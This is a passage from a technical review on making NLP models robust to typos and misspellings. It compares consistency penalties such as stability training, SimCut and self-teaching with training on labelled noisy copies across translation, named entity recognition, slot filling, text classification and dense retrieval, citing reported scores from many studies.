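| Penalty, only the dropout differs | 34.70 | 34.10 |
| Penalty, both differ | 35.11 | 34.22 |

With identical dropout, the penalty scored 0.82 points higher than training on labelled noisy copies for German and 0.13 lower for Romanian. With identical words and different dropout, the penalty did better than either of these, so most of the gain on clean text did not come from noisy input.

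The comparison with labelled copies is also uneven, because the penalty requires two forward passes per sentence, while the baseline made only one, over the noisy copy. The table doesn't include plain augmentation, with labels on both copies, or combined training.

*Bi-SimCut* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to comparing the penalty with combined training. Token Cutoff, an existing method, blanks out words and uses labels on both copies plus a penalty. Gao and colleagues removed the labels on the noisy copy and called the result SimCut. On a small dataset of 160,000 sentence pairs, SimCut scored 30.98 for English–German, against 30.89 for Token Cutoff, and 37.81 for German–English, against 37.61. The labels on the noisy copies apparently added nothing once the model had the penalty. This reverses the 2018 pattern, in which those labels mattered more than the discriminator.

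One possible reason is that a decoder penalty acts much like a label when the prediction from clean text is good, while the discriminator gives the decoder no such target.

The dropout effect is large here too. R-Drop, which compares two passes of the same sentence with no noise added to the words, scored 30.73 and 37.30. Its gain over an ordinary Transformer was over four fifths of SimCut's.

Gao and colleagues also tested German–English translation with 10% of the source words replaced at random:

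| Training | Clean | Noisy | Robustness drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.99 | 25.70 | 9.29 |
| Labelled word replacements | 35.67 | 27.24 | 8.43 |
| R-Drop | 37.30 | 27.19 | 10.11 |
| SimCut | 37.81 | 27.93 | 9.88 |

SimCut had the best score on noisy text, but only because it started from a better score on clean text. Its score fell slightly more than the ordinary model's. Labelled word replacements gave the smallest drop, as expected, since the test used the same kind of noise. SimCut is still the better choice for a user who wants the best translation.

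Holding the clean output fixed with a stop-gradient lowered SimCut's scores from 30.98 to 30.29 and from 37.81 to 36.91, which goes against the usual argument for using one. Guo and colleagues' analysis suggests an explanation. If the noisy copy gives the better prediction for a third of the words, a fixed clean target makes those predictions worse. Dropout adds to the problem because it makes the clean output only one of many possible for the same sentence. Typos probably improve predictions less often than blanked-out words do, but for translation it seems worth trying training both with and without the stop-gradient.

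### From replaced words to typos

None of these penalty experiments used character noise, so none of them isolates what a consistency term adds for typos. Their results may not carry over to typos, because Guo and colleagues, who also tested other kinds of noise, concluded that a model becomes robust to a kind of noise only if it trains on that kind. Karpukhin and colleagues did train a Transformer on typos, but they used only augmentation, without a consistency term.

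A useful test would add a decoder penalty to their setup and compare it with plain augmentation on the same misspelled sentences. It would also need a control that combines augmentation with a penalty between two passes of the clean sentence, as in R-Drop. If the control did as well on misspelled text as the penalty between clean and misspelled copies, the gain would come from dropout, and pairing clean and misspelled text would be unnecessary.

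I suspect the pairing would add little for a model that already trains on plenty of labelled typos, but the word-level results are too mixed for me to be confident.

### Do large translation models still need this training?

Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, added typos to between 10% and 100% of the words in a standard test set. They scored the translations with COMET, a trained model that rates a translation against the source and a reference. For each system, they fitted a straight line to the COMET points lost as the share of misspelled words increased. The last four columns show the loss this line predicts for English–French if every word has a typo.

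| Model | Parameters | Clean score | Swapped letters | Missing letter | Doubled letter | Neighbouring key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 233 million | 87.74 | 71.0 | 64.3 | 47.4 | 73.4 |
| NLLB | 3.3 billion | 88.11 | 21.8 | 21.6 | 3.6 | 25.1 |
| Tower | 7 billion | 88.79 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 2.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | undisclosed | 88.83 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 8.2 |

OPUS is a conventional model for a single language pair, NLLB translates between about 200 languages, and Tower is a language model adapted for translation. These three and GPT-3.5 score within about a point of each other on clean text, but swapped letters lower OPUS's score roughly 16 times as much as GPT-3.5's. Neither NLLB nor Tower was trained specifically to be robust.

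It isn't clear what made the newer models so much better. Size and the number of languages don't fully explain it. M2M, a multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters, was almost as fragile as OPUS, while a version of NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters was nearly as robust as the larger one. Tokenization doesn't explain it either. Neighbouring-key typos raised the average number of tokens per English word from 1.25 to 2.71 for OPUS and from 1.24 to 2.23 for GPT-3.5, so words were heavily fragmented for GPT-3.5 too.

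Tolerance of misspellings varies by language. When GPT-3.5 translated into English, the predicted loss from swapped letters was 4.4 points for German and 20.9 for Korean.

The same ranking appears on real social media text. Peters and Martins translated English tweets and hand-corrected versions of them into German, and estimated translation quality without references. The original tweets scored lower than the corrected ones by 6.5 points with OPUS, 2.7 with NLLB, 1.7 with Tower and 1.2 with GPT-3.5. Those tweets contain abbreviations and slang as well as typos, so training on misspellings alone would probably recover only part of the lost quality. Karpukhin and colleagues found that their typo training did not seem to help with non-standard social media text.

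These figures put a rough limit on what typo training can achieve. In one collection of Reddit posts, an estimated 2.2% of the English words are misspelled. If the loss is proportional to the number of typos, swapped letters at that rate would lower the COMET score by about 1.5 points for OPUS, 0.5 for NLLB and 0.1 for GPT-3.5. A perfect method could recover no more than that, unless it also improved the model on clean text, as the penalties above did. The gain on clean text may also be smaller in stronger models. When Gao and colleagues started from mBART, a model pretrained on text in many languages, SimCut added 0.8 BLEU, compared with 2.8 for a model trained from scratch. This comparison is rough because the text was prepared and scored differently in the two experiments.

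GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and there is less evidence on how newer models translate misspelled text. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Pan and colleagues in which GPT-4 was the most robust of the language models tested and came close to human resilience. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but misspelled only the instruction, not the text to be translated. The errors mostly made models add unwanted text or answer in the wrong language, and did little harm to the translation itself. Changing the wording of the prompt usually mattered more than misspelling it.

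Typo training therefore looks most useful for small models, such as those that have to run cheaply or on a phone. Even for these, an alternative is to correct the source text before translating it. Peters and Martins trained a corrector with 1.2 billion parameters, which raised OPUS's score by more than 40 COMET points when at least half the words had typos and lowered it by at most 0.11 points on clean text. The corrector made GPT-3.5's translations slightly worse. It is also about five times as large as the English–French OPUS model, so it is a poor fit when the model has to be small. JamSpell, a conventional spellchecker that runs quickly on a laptop, lowered scores on clean text by less than half a point but repaired fewer errors.

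On the Reddit posts, both correctors lowered every model's score by at least a point, because the text had few typos to fix and the correctors introduced new errors. Further training on translated Reddit posts raised OPUS's English–French score from 77.5 to 79.4 and NLLB's from 79.2 to 80.9.

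## Results in classification and sequence labelling

In direct comparisons on misspelled text for classification and sequence labelling, plain augmentation usually scored slightly higher than stability training. Adding a consistency penalty to training on labelled noisy copies barely changed the scores on misspelled text in two studies, and a third reported a gain based on a handful of sentences.

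### Finding names in noisy text

The most direct comparison is in *NAT*, which tested named entity recognition, the task of marking the names of people, places and organizations in a sentence. Typos can make a model miss a name. In a line of sports results, the ordinary model marked "Switzerland" as a place but missed it when it was spelled "swizzerland".

The researchers trained eight kinds of model on one English and two German datasets. Each model represented the text as word vectors, which a small recurrent network used to assign the labels. Most of the vectors came from pretrained models such as BERT. Training changed the recurrent network but not the pretrained models, so neither method could improve BERT's vector for "swizzerland", only how the recurrent network used it.

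Both methods used the same generator of random letter edits, at a noise rate of 10% of characters, and gave the loss term for the noisy copy a weight of 1.0. In stability training, this term was the KL divergence from the clean to the noisy output, summed over the words of the sentence.

The tests used other kinds of noise, harsher than everyday typing errors. One inserted scanning errors at the frequencies measured for the Tesseract program. Two others replaced words with real misspellings from published lists, which changed about half the words in the English text.

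The table shows F1 scores on text with scanning errors. CoNLL and GermEval are the datasets. FLAIR and ELMo are pretrained models like BERT but have older designs.

| Dataset | Word vectors | Clean text only | Augmentation | Stability training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English CoNLL | FLAIR | 76.44 | 84.79 | 84.39 |
| English CoNLL | BERT | 68.23 | 79.34 | 78.22 |
| English CoNLL | ELMo | 72.90 | 84.09 | 83.86 |
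| English CoNLL | Word and character vectors | 71.15 | 81.09 | 80.33 |
| German CoNLL | FLAIR | 66.93 | 75.90 | 75.08 |
| German CoNLL | Word and character vectors | 59.15 | 67.67 | 67.72 |
| GermEval | FLAIR | 58.64 | 72.02 | 70.15 |
| GermEval | Word and character vectors | 52.48 | 63.74 | 62.29 |

Augmentation raised F1 by an average of 8.3 points over ordinary training across the three noisy tests, and stability training raised it by 7.3. Augmentation had the higher mean in 20 of the 24 noisy comparisons, although one of those leads was only 0.01 points. Its average lead was 2.4 points on GermEval and 0.6 on the other two datasets. On clean text, augmentation gained an average of 0.20 points over ordinary training, while stability training lost 0.15.

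These 24 comparisons involve only eight pairs of trained models, each tested on three kinds of noise, so they are not independent. The researchers repeated every experiment five times but report no spread for the clean scores, which suggests that they drew new test noise each time without retraining the models. If so, the reported spread leaves out variation between training runs. Still, augmentation had the higher average over the noisy tests in all eight pairs, which would be surprising if the two methods were equally effective.

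The difference may be partly due to the equal weights, which the researchers did not tune for each method. They searched over weights and noise rates only for the English FLAIR model, not on GermEval, where the gap was largest. In that search, 1.0 was within the best range of weights, and every noise rate above zero improved the scores on noisy text. Their follow-up, *Empirical Error Modeling Improves Robustness of Noisy Neural Sequence Labeling*, kept the weight at 1.0 for both methods, so it doesn't show whether tuning each method separately would change the difference.

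The final layer of these models may also give augmentation an advantage. It is a conditional random field, which scores whole sequences of labels, so it can learn that the end of a name has to follow a beginning. Augmentation trains this layer on noisy text, whereas stability training trains it only on clean sentences, because the stability penalty compares the probabilities for each word before they reach the layer.

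The experiment also did not test combined training, which the researchers mention as future work. They expected it to help because stability training did slightly better on places and augmentation did slightly better on organizations. That is a weak reason, since any two separately trained models will differ on some types of name.

### The same comparison on booking requests

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran a similar comparison on slot filling in *Towards Robust and Generalizable Training*. In slot filling, a booking assistant picks out the details of a request, such as the type of food and the part of town. They trained on about 56,000 clean requests and tested on their Noise-SF dataset, which contains 861 requests that crowd workers had rewritten with typos, such as "i 'm loking for a musem to visit".

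The researchers made the noisy training copies with random letter edits modelled on NAT's. They then tried three losses on the copies, one at a time, each with a weight of 1.0. The first row of the table shows ordinary training. They used a program to add typos to SNIPS, a separate dataset of requests to a voice assistant.

| Loss on the noisy copy | Noise-SF, clean | Noise-SF, typos | SNIPS, clean | SNIPS, typos |
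|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8 | 64.3 | 93.9 | 55.7 |
| Cross-entropy with the label | 96.0 | 76.3 | 93.7 | 77.7 |
| KL penalty on outputs | 96.2 | 73.7 | 76.3 | 62.8 |
| Squared difference of internal vectors | 95.9 | 71.9 | 91.4 | 63.5 |

On Noise-SF, the KL penalty gained 9.4 points, compared with 12.0 from labels, without harming the clean score. On SNIPS, it lowered the clean score by 17.6 points. It also had the smallest robustness drop of the four, at 13.5 points compared with 16.0 for augmentation, but it scored at least about 15 points below augmentation on both clean and misspelled text.

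The most likely cause is the weight of the penalties. On Noise-SF, Liu, Wang and colleagues noticed that both penalties were much smaller than the cross-entropy, and they suggest that careful tuning might improve the results. Although a weight of 1.0 may have been too low for Noise-SF, it was apparently too high for SNIPS. They kept the weights equal to make the comparison easier, but in practice this favours augmentation, because its loss is on the same scale as the ordinary task loss.

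Besides editing letters, they altered the training copies by replacing words with words that sound alike or by erasing parts of the word vectors. For all six alterations on which they tried every loss, using labels gave a score on typos 0.2 to 2.6 points higher than the KL penalty did. The penalty on internal vectors beat labels for two of the six, both of which set random parts of the word vectors to zero. Neither of these two alterations raised the score on typos above 68, so they were no substitute for training on misspelled text.

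A large BERT model scored 67.6 on typos after ordinary training, only 3.3 points more than the recurrent model in the table, so switching models did not solve the problem. Training on labelled examples with letter edits raised BERT's score to 78.0. The BERT results don't include training with a penalty on misspelled copies, so they can't be used to compare the two methods.

### Adding a penalty to labelled typos

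Neither of these studies tried combined training. *Joint Character-Level Word Embedding and Adversarial Stability Training to Defend Adversarial Text* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared it with augmentation on AG News, a collection of short news items on four topics.

Their classifier builds each word's vector from its letters, so it can represent unseen misspellings, whereas an ordinary word-level model replaces all unknown words with the same placeholder. For each training text, they made a copy in which every word had one random edit (a swap, substitution, deletion or insertion). The consistency penalty was the average squared difference between the vectors of each word and its misspelling. Each word has exactly one vector, so the text and its copy always line up word for word. The penalty and the loss on the labelled copies both had a weight of 1.0.

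The tests used two kinds of misspelling. In the first, an attack program estimated which words influenced the classifier most, then edited them in that order, one change per word, until the edits added up to 30 letters. This is severe, since the average item has 47 words. The second test took a list of real misspellings and misspelled every word that appeared in it. Scores are accuracy in percent.

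| Model and training | Clean | Attack | Real misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level model, clean text only | 92.22 | 53.41 | 82.50 |
| Letter-based model, clean text only | 91.96 | 70.99 | 87.88 |
| Letter-based model, penalty | 91.70 | 76.04 | 88.25 |
| Letter-based model, labelled copies | 91.88 | 84.44 | 89.39 |
| Letter-based model, labelled copies and penalty | 92.24 | 84.34 | 89.45 |

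Used alone, the penalty raised accuracy under attack by 5.1 points, while labelled copies raised it by 13.5. When added to training on labelled copies, the penalty lowered accuracy under attack by 0.10 points and raised accuracy on real misspellings by 0.06, or roughly eight and five items out of about 7,600 in the test set. Building words from letters mattered far more on real misspellings than either kind of training.

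The combination looks better on clean text, where the penalty added 0.36 points. However, Liu, Zhang and colleagues tried 16 pairs of weights on this dataset and chose the pair with the best clean score, so some of that gain probably comes from this choice. The model was most robust to the attack when the penalty weight was 2 and the label weight was 1, so a stronger penalty may have helped a little. The model did badly whenever the label weight was small.

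The penalty may have added so little partly because it trains only the part of the model that turns letters into word vectors, which the labelled copies already train along with the rest of the classifier. A penalty on the outputs might have had a different effect.

### A penalty alongside several kinds of noise

Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021), in *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*, tested a penalty on outputs as part of a broader study of chatbots. Their BERT model had to identify what a user wanted, such as booking a flight, and label the details. They trained it on misspellings, abbreviations, capital letters, synonyms, paraphrases and other variations. For the test, they replaced 15% of the words with real misspellings.

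Misspellings hardly affected whether the model recognized the user's intent, because the rest of the request usually made the intent clear. They caused more errors in the labels on individual words. The model handled "suntday" for "sunday" but was more likely to mislabel "nite" for "night".

The penalty was the distance between the model's logits on the original and altered requests, for both intent and word labels. It was added to training on labelled copies, making this combined training. The table gives F1 scores for word labels on flight requests (ATIS) and SNIPS, averaged over three training runs.

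| Training | ATIS, clean | ATIS, misspelled | SNIPS, clean | SNIPS, misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 94.5 | 86.5 | 97.0 | 91.2 |
| Labelled misspellings | 94.5 | 94.6 | 96.6 | 94.9 |
| Equal mixture of noise types | 94.5 | 93.3 | 96.4 | 93.9 |
| Tuned mixture of noise types | 94.5 | 95.0 | 95.8 | 94.6 |
| Mixture and logit penalty | 94.2 | 92.8 | 95.8 | 94.6 |

The clean scores are averages over the clean versions of several test sets, some of them small, so a score on misspelled text can be higher than the clean score beside it.

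In the last row, the ATIS model with the penalty was probably trained on the equal mixture, although Sengupta and colleagues describe the penalty as an addition to the tuned mixture. On ATIS requests in capital letters, this model scored 84.2, close to the equal mixture's 85.3 and far from the tuned mixture's 94.9. If it did use the equal mixture, the penalty lowered the score on misspelled ATIS requests by 0.5 points. If it used the tuned mixture, the loss was 2.2 points. On SNIPS, where the model with the penalty appears to have used the tuned mixture, the score on misspelled requests did not change.

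The results on both datasets don't support adding the penalty for misspellings. However, they only partly test a typo penalty, because the penalty also compared requests with their paraphrases and abbreviations. A weight that suits all of these may be wrong for misspellings alone.

### A larger gain from very few examples

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2021) reported a clearer benefit in *Robust Learning for Text Classification with Multi-source Noise Simulation*. They built classifiers that detect metaphors, personification and parallel phrasing in essays by Chinese schoolchildren. Handwriting recognition software transcribed the essays, and some of its mistakes go well beyond typos. In one example, it turned a sentence about a tortoise meditating into something like "jet black box", from which no reader could recover the meaning.

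They simulated such errors in three ways. One method replaced characters at the rates seen in real scans, another used a translation model trained on about 40,000 pairs of correct and scanned text, and the third replaced the words that mattered most to the classifier with likely misreadings. In each round of training, they kept only the noisy copies whose internal vectors were furthest from those of the clean text, an approach called hard-example mining.

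The loss was α times the task loss plus 1 − α times the cosine distance between the clean and noisy outputs. The experiments used α = 1, 0.75 and 0.5, which give the cosine distance weights of 0, 1/3 and 1 relative to the task loss. The task loss apparently covered the noisy copies too, which makes this combined training.

For the tests, more than 20 people copied out the essay sentences by hand, and two commercial programs converted photographs of the copies to text. The test text therefore contained real scanning errors, which most of the other studies simulated. On text from the program that made more errors, BERT's F1 score for finding metaphors was 83.8 after training on clean text, 85.2 after training on labelled copies from all three generators, and 87.1 when mining and the penalty were added.

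Xu and colleagues also removed the penalty while keeping the mining, and report that the score fell by 4.1 points. That would put it at about 83.0, below the 85.2 from labelled copies without mining or a penalty, so mining alone would have made the classifier worse. This could happen if the mining, like other searches for hard pairs, tends to pick copies that have lost their meaning. The penalty might then offset some of that damage. Together, mining and the penalty would add about 1.9 points over labelled copies alone, much less than the 4.1 points attributed to the penalty.

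Even those 1.9 points are uncertain, because they come from about five sentences. Of the 2,064 sentences in the test, only 156 contain a metaphor. The full method found about 135 of these and the simple mixture about 130, with roughly the same number of false alarms. The test for parallel phrasing has only 48 positive examples, of which the full method found 35 and the mixture 32. The paper reports no repeated training runs, which would help to show whether such small differences recur.

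### Other ways to get similar gains

If a consistency penalty adds little to training on labelled typos, other changes may be more worthwhile. Sengupta and colleagues tried one that requires no misspellings. During training, they sometimes split correctly spelled words into unusual pieces, so BERT might receive "fly" as "f" and "ly". This raised the word-label score on misspelled ATIS requests from 86.5 to 92.7, about three quarters of the gain from labelled misspellings. The result fits the idea that unfamiliar fragments cause part of the trouble with typos. But the method lowered the clean score by 1.7 points on ATIS and by 3.1 on SNIPS, where it raised the misspelled score by only 1.0. Training on labelled misspellings gave larger gains and barely lowered the clean scores.

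A model can also be trained on misspellings before it learns any particular task. Krone, Sengupta and Mansour (2021), in *On the Robustness of Goal Oriented Dialogue Systems to Real-World Noise*, explain that one round of this training could serve every later use of the model, whereas augmentation has to be repeated for each task. They continued BERT's general training for 9,500 steps on text with 5% misspellings. This improved labelling of misspelled SNIPS requests by only 0.7 points, compared with about 4 points from adding misspellings to the labelled data. The extra training may have been too short to help more.

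Correcting the text first is less dependable. The NAT researchers found that a spellchecker gave no benefit and lowered accuracy on clean text. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that correctors helped, but less on real misspellings than on artificial ones. Averaged over five datasets, a classifier with a context-aware corrector lost 8.9% of its accuracy when attacked with artificial misspellings and 14.7% on real ones. Their best letter-based model, trained with labelled copies and the penalty, lost 6.8% under attack and 5.2% on real misspellings. The attack changed each word only once, so the original was easy to guess, while people's misspellings can differ from the correct word by several letters.

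Training on labelled misspelled text still helps newer models. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) reports that training Qwen2.5-1.5B on noisy copies raised its accuracy on noisy AG News items by 13 points at a noise level of 0.3. Its accuracy on clean items went from 67% to 68%, far below the 92% of the small classifiers from 2020, so the model may have had little training on the task, and the gain might be smaller for a better classifier. For the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adjusting only about 0.5% of the parameters raised accuracy on noisy film reviews by 5, 6 and 19 points at noise levels of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with no loss on clean reviews.

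Neither Qwen experiment included a consistency penalty, but the same researchers came closer to one with BERT models that turn sentences into vectors. They trained two of these models with the same contrastive loss, but replaced half of one model's matching pairs with clean–noisy pairs. These pairs made that model more tolerant of character noise but not of other kinds. Mixing character, keyboard and word noise gave equal protection against character noise and kept the model's tolerance of changed words.

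## Results in search with misspelled queries

In search, a consistency penalty that used no labelled misspelled queries did slightly better than plain augmentation, whereas augmentation usually does better in classification and labelling. In the main comparison, the penalty scored 0.237 on misspelled queries against 0.227 for augmentation with one model, and 0.274 against 0.258 with another. Building word vectors from letters or correcting the spelling first helped more than the penalty did.

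### Turning a query into a ranking

The experiments use dense retrieval, in which a model turns each query and passage into a vector. A passage's score is the dot product of its vector and the query's, and the search returns the passages with the highest scores. In training, a softmax turns the scores of a set of candidate passages into an output distribution by raising e to each score and dividing by the sum of the results. For example, scores of 4, 3 and 0 become (0.72, 0.27, 0.01). If a typo changes the scores to 2, 3 and 1, the distribution becomes (0.24, 0.67, 0.09), and the second passage wrongly ranks first.

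Search queries are short, so one typo can change much of the query. Queries in MS MARCO, a standard test collection built from Bing searches, average seven tokens. Zhuang and Zuccon (2022) found in *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers* that a typo usually changes two or three of those tokens.

### Self-teaching

Zhuang and Zuccon's method, self-teaching, trains the model to rank passages for a misspelled query as it does for the clean one:

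1. Misspell one word of the training query.
2. Score the same candidate passages for both versions.
3. Add the cross-entropy of the clean query's distribution with the label to the KL divergence between the two distributions, holding the clean one fixed.

The loss has no label term for the misspelled query, so self-teaching is stability training. In the example above, the penalty raises the first passage's score for the misspelled query and lowers the second's.

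Zhuang and Zuccon write the KL divergence from misspelled to clean. Zhuang, Shou and colleagues (2023) reuse the method in *Typos-aware Bottlenecked Pre-Training for Robust Dense Retrieval* but write the divergence in the opposite direction, so it is unclear which direction the original experiments used. The two directions give 0.52 and 0.51 in the example, but they differ much more after a severe typo. The stop-gradient made training more stable and slightly improved the results, whereas it had lowered SimCut's translation scores.

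### Keeping different queries apart

Moving a misspelled query's vector towards that of its clean version may not be enough if a different query's vector is also nearby. For example, the vector for "capital of Austria" with a typo could still be close to the one for "capital of Australia".

Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2023), in *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval*, therefore also train the model in the other direction, from a passage to the queries in the batch. Their method, dual self-teaching, has four loss terms:

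0.25·CE(passages) + 0.25·CE(queries) + 0.4·KL(passages) + 0.1·KL(queries)

"Passages" means a distribution over passages for a given query, and "queries" means one over queries for a given passage. Both cross-entropy terms use only clean queries. The term over queries trains the model to pick the right query for each passage, which pushes similar queries apart. The KL terms compare each clean query with 40 misspelled copies and average the results. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) describes an earlier method that also matched scores in both directions.

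### The main comparison

Tasawong and colleagues retrained the competing methods under the same settings and tested them on 6,980 MS MARCO queries, with ten misspelled versions of each. Each query scores 1 if the first relevant passage is at the top of the results, 1/2 if it is second, and so on down to 1/10, or zero if the top ten contain none. The table gives the average over queries, called MRR@10. CharacterBERT is a version of BERT that builds each word's vector from its letters.

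| Training | BERT, misspelled | BERT, clean | CharacterBERT, misspelled | CharacterBERT, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean queries only | 0.143 | 0.331 | 0.162 | 0.321 |
| Augmentation | 0.227 | 0.334 | 0.258 | 0.326 |
| Augmentation and contrastive loss | 0.234 | 0.335 | 0.263 | 0.330 |
| Self-teaching | 0.237 | 0.333 | 0.274 | 0.332 |
| Dual self-teaching | 0.260 | 0.336 | 0.288 | 0.332 |

Most of the improvement comes from training on misspelled queries. Augmentation raised BERT's score by 0.084, and self-teaching scored only 0.010 higher than augmentation. With augmentation, switching from BERT to CharacterBERT raised the score by 0.031, about three times the gain from self-teaching. No method lowered the scores on clean queries.

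In Zhuang and Zuccon's own experiments, self-teaching scored 0.013 higher than augmentation with BERT and 0.012 higher with CharacterBERT, but only the BERT difference was statistically significant. Their comparison gives self-teaching a slight advantage because it always trains on both the clean and misspelled versions of a query, while augmentation misspells each query with a set probability and so uses only one version at a time.

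Better training on clean queries also helps. ANCE, a BERT-type model that trains on wrong passages chosen to be hard to tell from the right one, scored 0.200 on misspelled queries without any typo training. In the same tests, ordinary BERT scored 0.136 and BERT with augmentation 0.215.

### Sixty real misspellings

The typos in MS MARCO come from the same kind of generator as the training typos. To test on real typos, Zhuang and Zuccon built DL-typo from 60 misspelled queries in a search engine's logs. Its main score, nDCG@10, is higher when the most relevant passages are nearer the top, and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table compares the two papers' results on the misspelled queries.

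| Model and training | Zhuang and Zuccon | Tasawong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, augmentation | 0.408 | 0.398 |
| BERT, self-teaching | 0.433 | 0.392 |
| BERT, dual self-teaching | | 0.432 |
| CharacterBERT, augmentation | 0.443 | 0.414 |
| CharacterBERT, self-teaching | 0.473 | 0.469 |
| CharacterBERT, dual self-teaching | | 0.529 |

For BERT, self-teaching scored higher than augmentation in the first paper and slightly lower, by 0.006, in the second. That deficit means little because, with 60 queries, changing one query's ranking from useless to perfect raises the average by 0.017. For CharacterBERT, self-teaching scored higher in both papers, though the difference in the first was not significant. Dual self-teaching had the highest score with both models.

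The results are somewhat less certain because human judges rated only passages that the first paper's models had ranked in the top ten. A later model can lose credit for finding a relevant passage that nobody rated.

A test on transcribed speech gives a rough idea of how self-teaching handles errors absent from training. Sidiropoulos, Vakulenko and Kanoulas (2022), in *On the Impact of Speech Recognition Errors in Passage Retrieval*, converted MS MARCO queries to audio and back to text. CharacterBERT with self-teaching on typos scored 0.164, compared with 0.130 for BERT with typo augmentation and 0.121 for BERT trained on clean queries. CharacterBERT itself or other differences in training may explain the higher score, because this model also did better on clean queries (0.325 against 0.291). BERT trained on labelled transcription errors scored highest, at 0.184, so training on the same kind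 of error as in the test mattered more than self-teaching.

### More copies or a second direction?

Dual self-teaching differs from self-teaching in both the number of misspelled copies and the use of a second direction. Tasawong and colleagues varied them separately, using BERT:

| Training | Copies per query | MRR@10, misspelled | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-teaching | 1 | 0.237 | |
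| Self-teaching | 40 | 0.249 | |
| Dual self-teaching | 1 | 0.251 | 18 |
| Dual self-teaching | 10 | 0.258 | 20 |
| Dual self-teaching | 20 | 0.260 | 23 |
| Dual self-teaching | 40 | 0.260 | 31 |
| Dual self-teaching | 60 | 0.260 | 39 |

Increasing the number of copies from one to 40 raised the score by 0.012 for self-teaching and 0.009 for dual self-teaching. Adding the second direction raised it by 0.014 with one copy and 0.011 with 40. The two changes contributed about equally to the total gain of 0.023.

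Twenty copies of each query were enough, and they added five hours to an 18-hour run. Extra copies take little compute because a query is a few words long and the model can reuse the passage vectors for every copy. In translation or document classification, the model would have to process the whole text again for each copy.

Most of the second direction's benefit came from its label term rather than its penalty. With 40 copies, removing the label term over queries lowered the score from 0.260 to 0.251, while removing the penalty over queries lowered it only to 0.257. Removing the penalty over passages lowered it much further, to 0.228.

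The label term alone doesn't help with typos. In *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning*, Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2024) added it to ordinary training on clean queries, and the score on misspelled queries stayed at 0.140. The label term seems to need a penalty that ties each misspelled query to its clean version, so that separating the clean queries also separates the misspelled ones.

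The comparison doesn't include augmentation with 20 or 40 labelled copies. If augmentation gained as much from extra copies as self-teaching did, it would reach about 0.239, compared with 0.249 for self-teaching with 40 copies.

### Labelling the misspelled copies as well

Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas also tested what happens when every misspelled copy counts as a correct match. In the passage-to-query direction, their multi-positive loss for a passage p is

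average over its queries q of −log [ e^(s(p, q)) / ( e^(s(p, q)) + Σ e^(s(p, r)) ) ]

Here s is the dot product, q runs over the clean query and its 40 misspelled copies, and the sum runs over the queries r that belong to other passages. A loss with one correct query would use only the clean q. They made the same change to three methods, all using BERT:

| Method | One correct match | All copies correct |
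|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss between queries | 0.170 | 0.178 |
| Passage-to-query labels | 0.140 | 0.213 |
| Dual self-teaching | 0.259 | 0.261 |

The large gain in the second row comes from adding misspelled queries to a method that had none. In the third row, adding labelled misspelled queries to a penalty, which makes it a form of combined training, gained only 0.002. The labels helped somewhat more on other measures, raising the share of relevant passages in the top 1,000 from 0.893 to 0.902 and the nDCG@10 on the real misspellings from 0.412 to 0.426. Both differences were significant.

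The first row helps to separate the effect of labels from that of a penalty. The contrastive loss, from *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (2022), pulls a query's vector towards its misspelled version and away from other queries. It reached 0.170 without labelled misspelled queries. In Tasawong and colleagues' similar setup, labels alone reached 0.227, and adding the contrastive loss raised this to 0.234. For this penalty, search shows the familiar pattern, in which most of the improvement comes from labels and the penalty adds a little. Self-teaching does better than labels, apparently because it compares rankings of passages.

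### Why matching rankings may work better than labels

The labels in this task contain little information. Each MS MARCO training query has about one labelled passage, and training treats the other 127 candidates as equally wrong. Some of them are probably good answers that nobody labelled. In DL-typo, where judges rated about 64 passages per query, an average of 14 were relevant.

Suppose the second passage in the earlier example also answers the query. Augmentation pushes the misspelled query away from that passage, because only the first passage is labelled as correct. Self-teaching moves the misspelled query's distribution towards (0.72, 0.27, 0.01), which keeps the second passage in second place. By contrast, a classifier that sorts news into four topics has few alternatives to rank, and the labelled topic is usually the only correct one.

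This explanation has limits. Only seven of the 127 wrong passages come from a keyword search for the query itself. The other 120 belong to other queries in the batch, so most are irrelevant and a good model already gives them almost no probability. Training on the clean query's label also pushes that query away from good answers that were not labelled, and the consistency penalty passes some of this error on to the misspelled query.

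In the last training stage, Zhuang and colleagues make their model's scores for both the clean and the misspelled query match those of a slower, more accurate ranking model. They keep self-teaching as an additional loss term. If the advantage of self-teaching comes from ranking many passages, it should shrink once the misspelled query also has these richer labels.

### Correcting the query first

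A good spell-checker did better than any of these training methods. Zhuang and Zuccon ran queries through Microsoft's Bing spell-checker before giving them to an ordinary BERT model. This setup scored 0.303 on MS MARCO's misspelled queries, compared with 0.263 for their best typo-trained model. On the real misspellings, its nDCG@10 was 0.716, compared with 0.473 for the typo-trained model. Dual self-teaching with CharacterBERT later reached 0.288 and 0.529, still below the spell-checker on both sets.

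With a weaker corrector, the rule-based pyspellchecker, BERT scored only 0.231 on misspelled queries, and its score on clean queries fell from 0.325 to 0.276 because the corrector changed correct words. Typo training avoids that risk and doesn't need a separate correction step. On a mixture of real clean and misspelled queries, CharacterBERT with self-teaching scored higher than ordinary BERT once about 8% of the queries had typos, although the difference became significant only at about 30%.

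### Embedding models built from large language models

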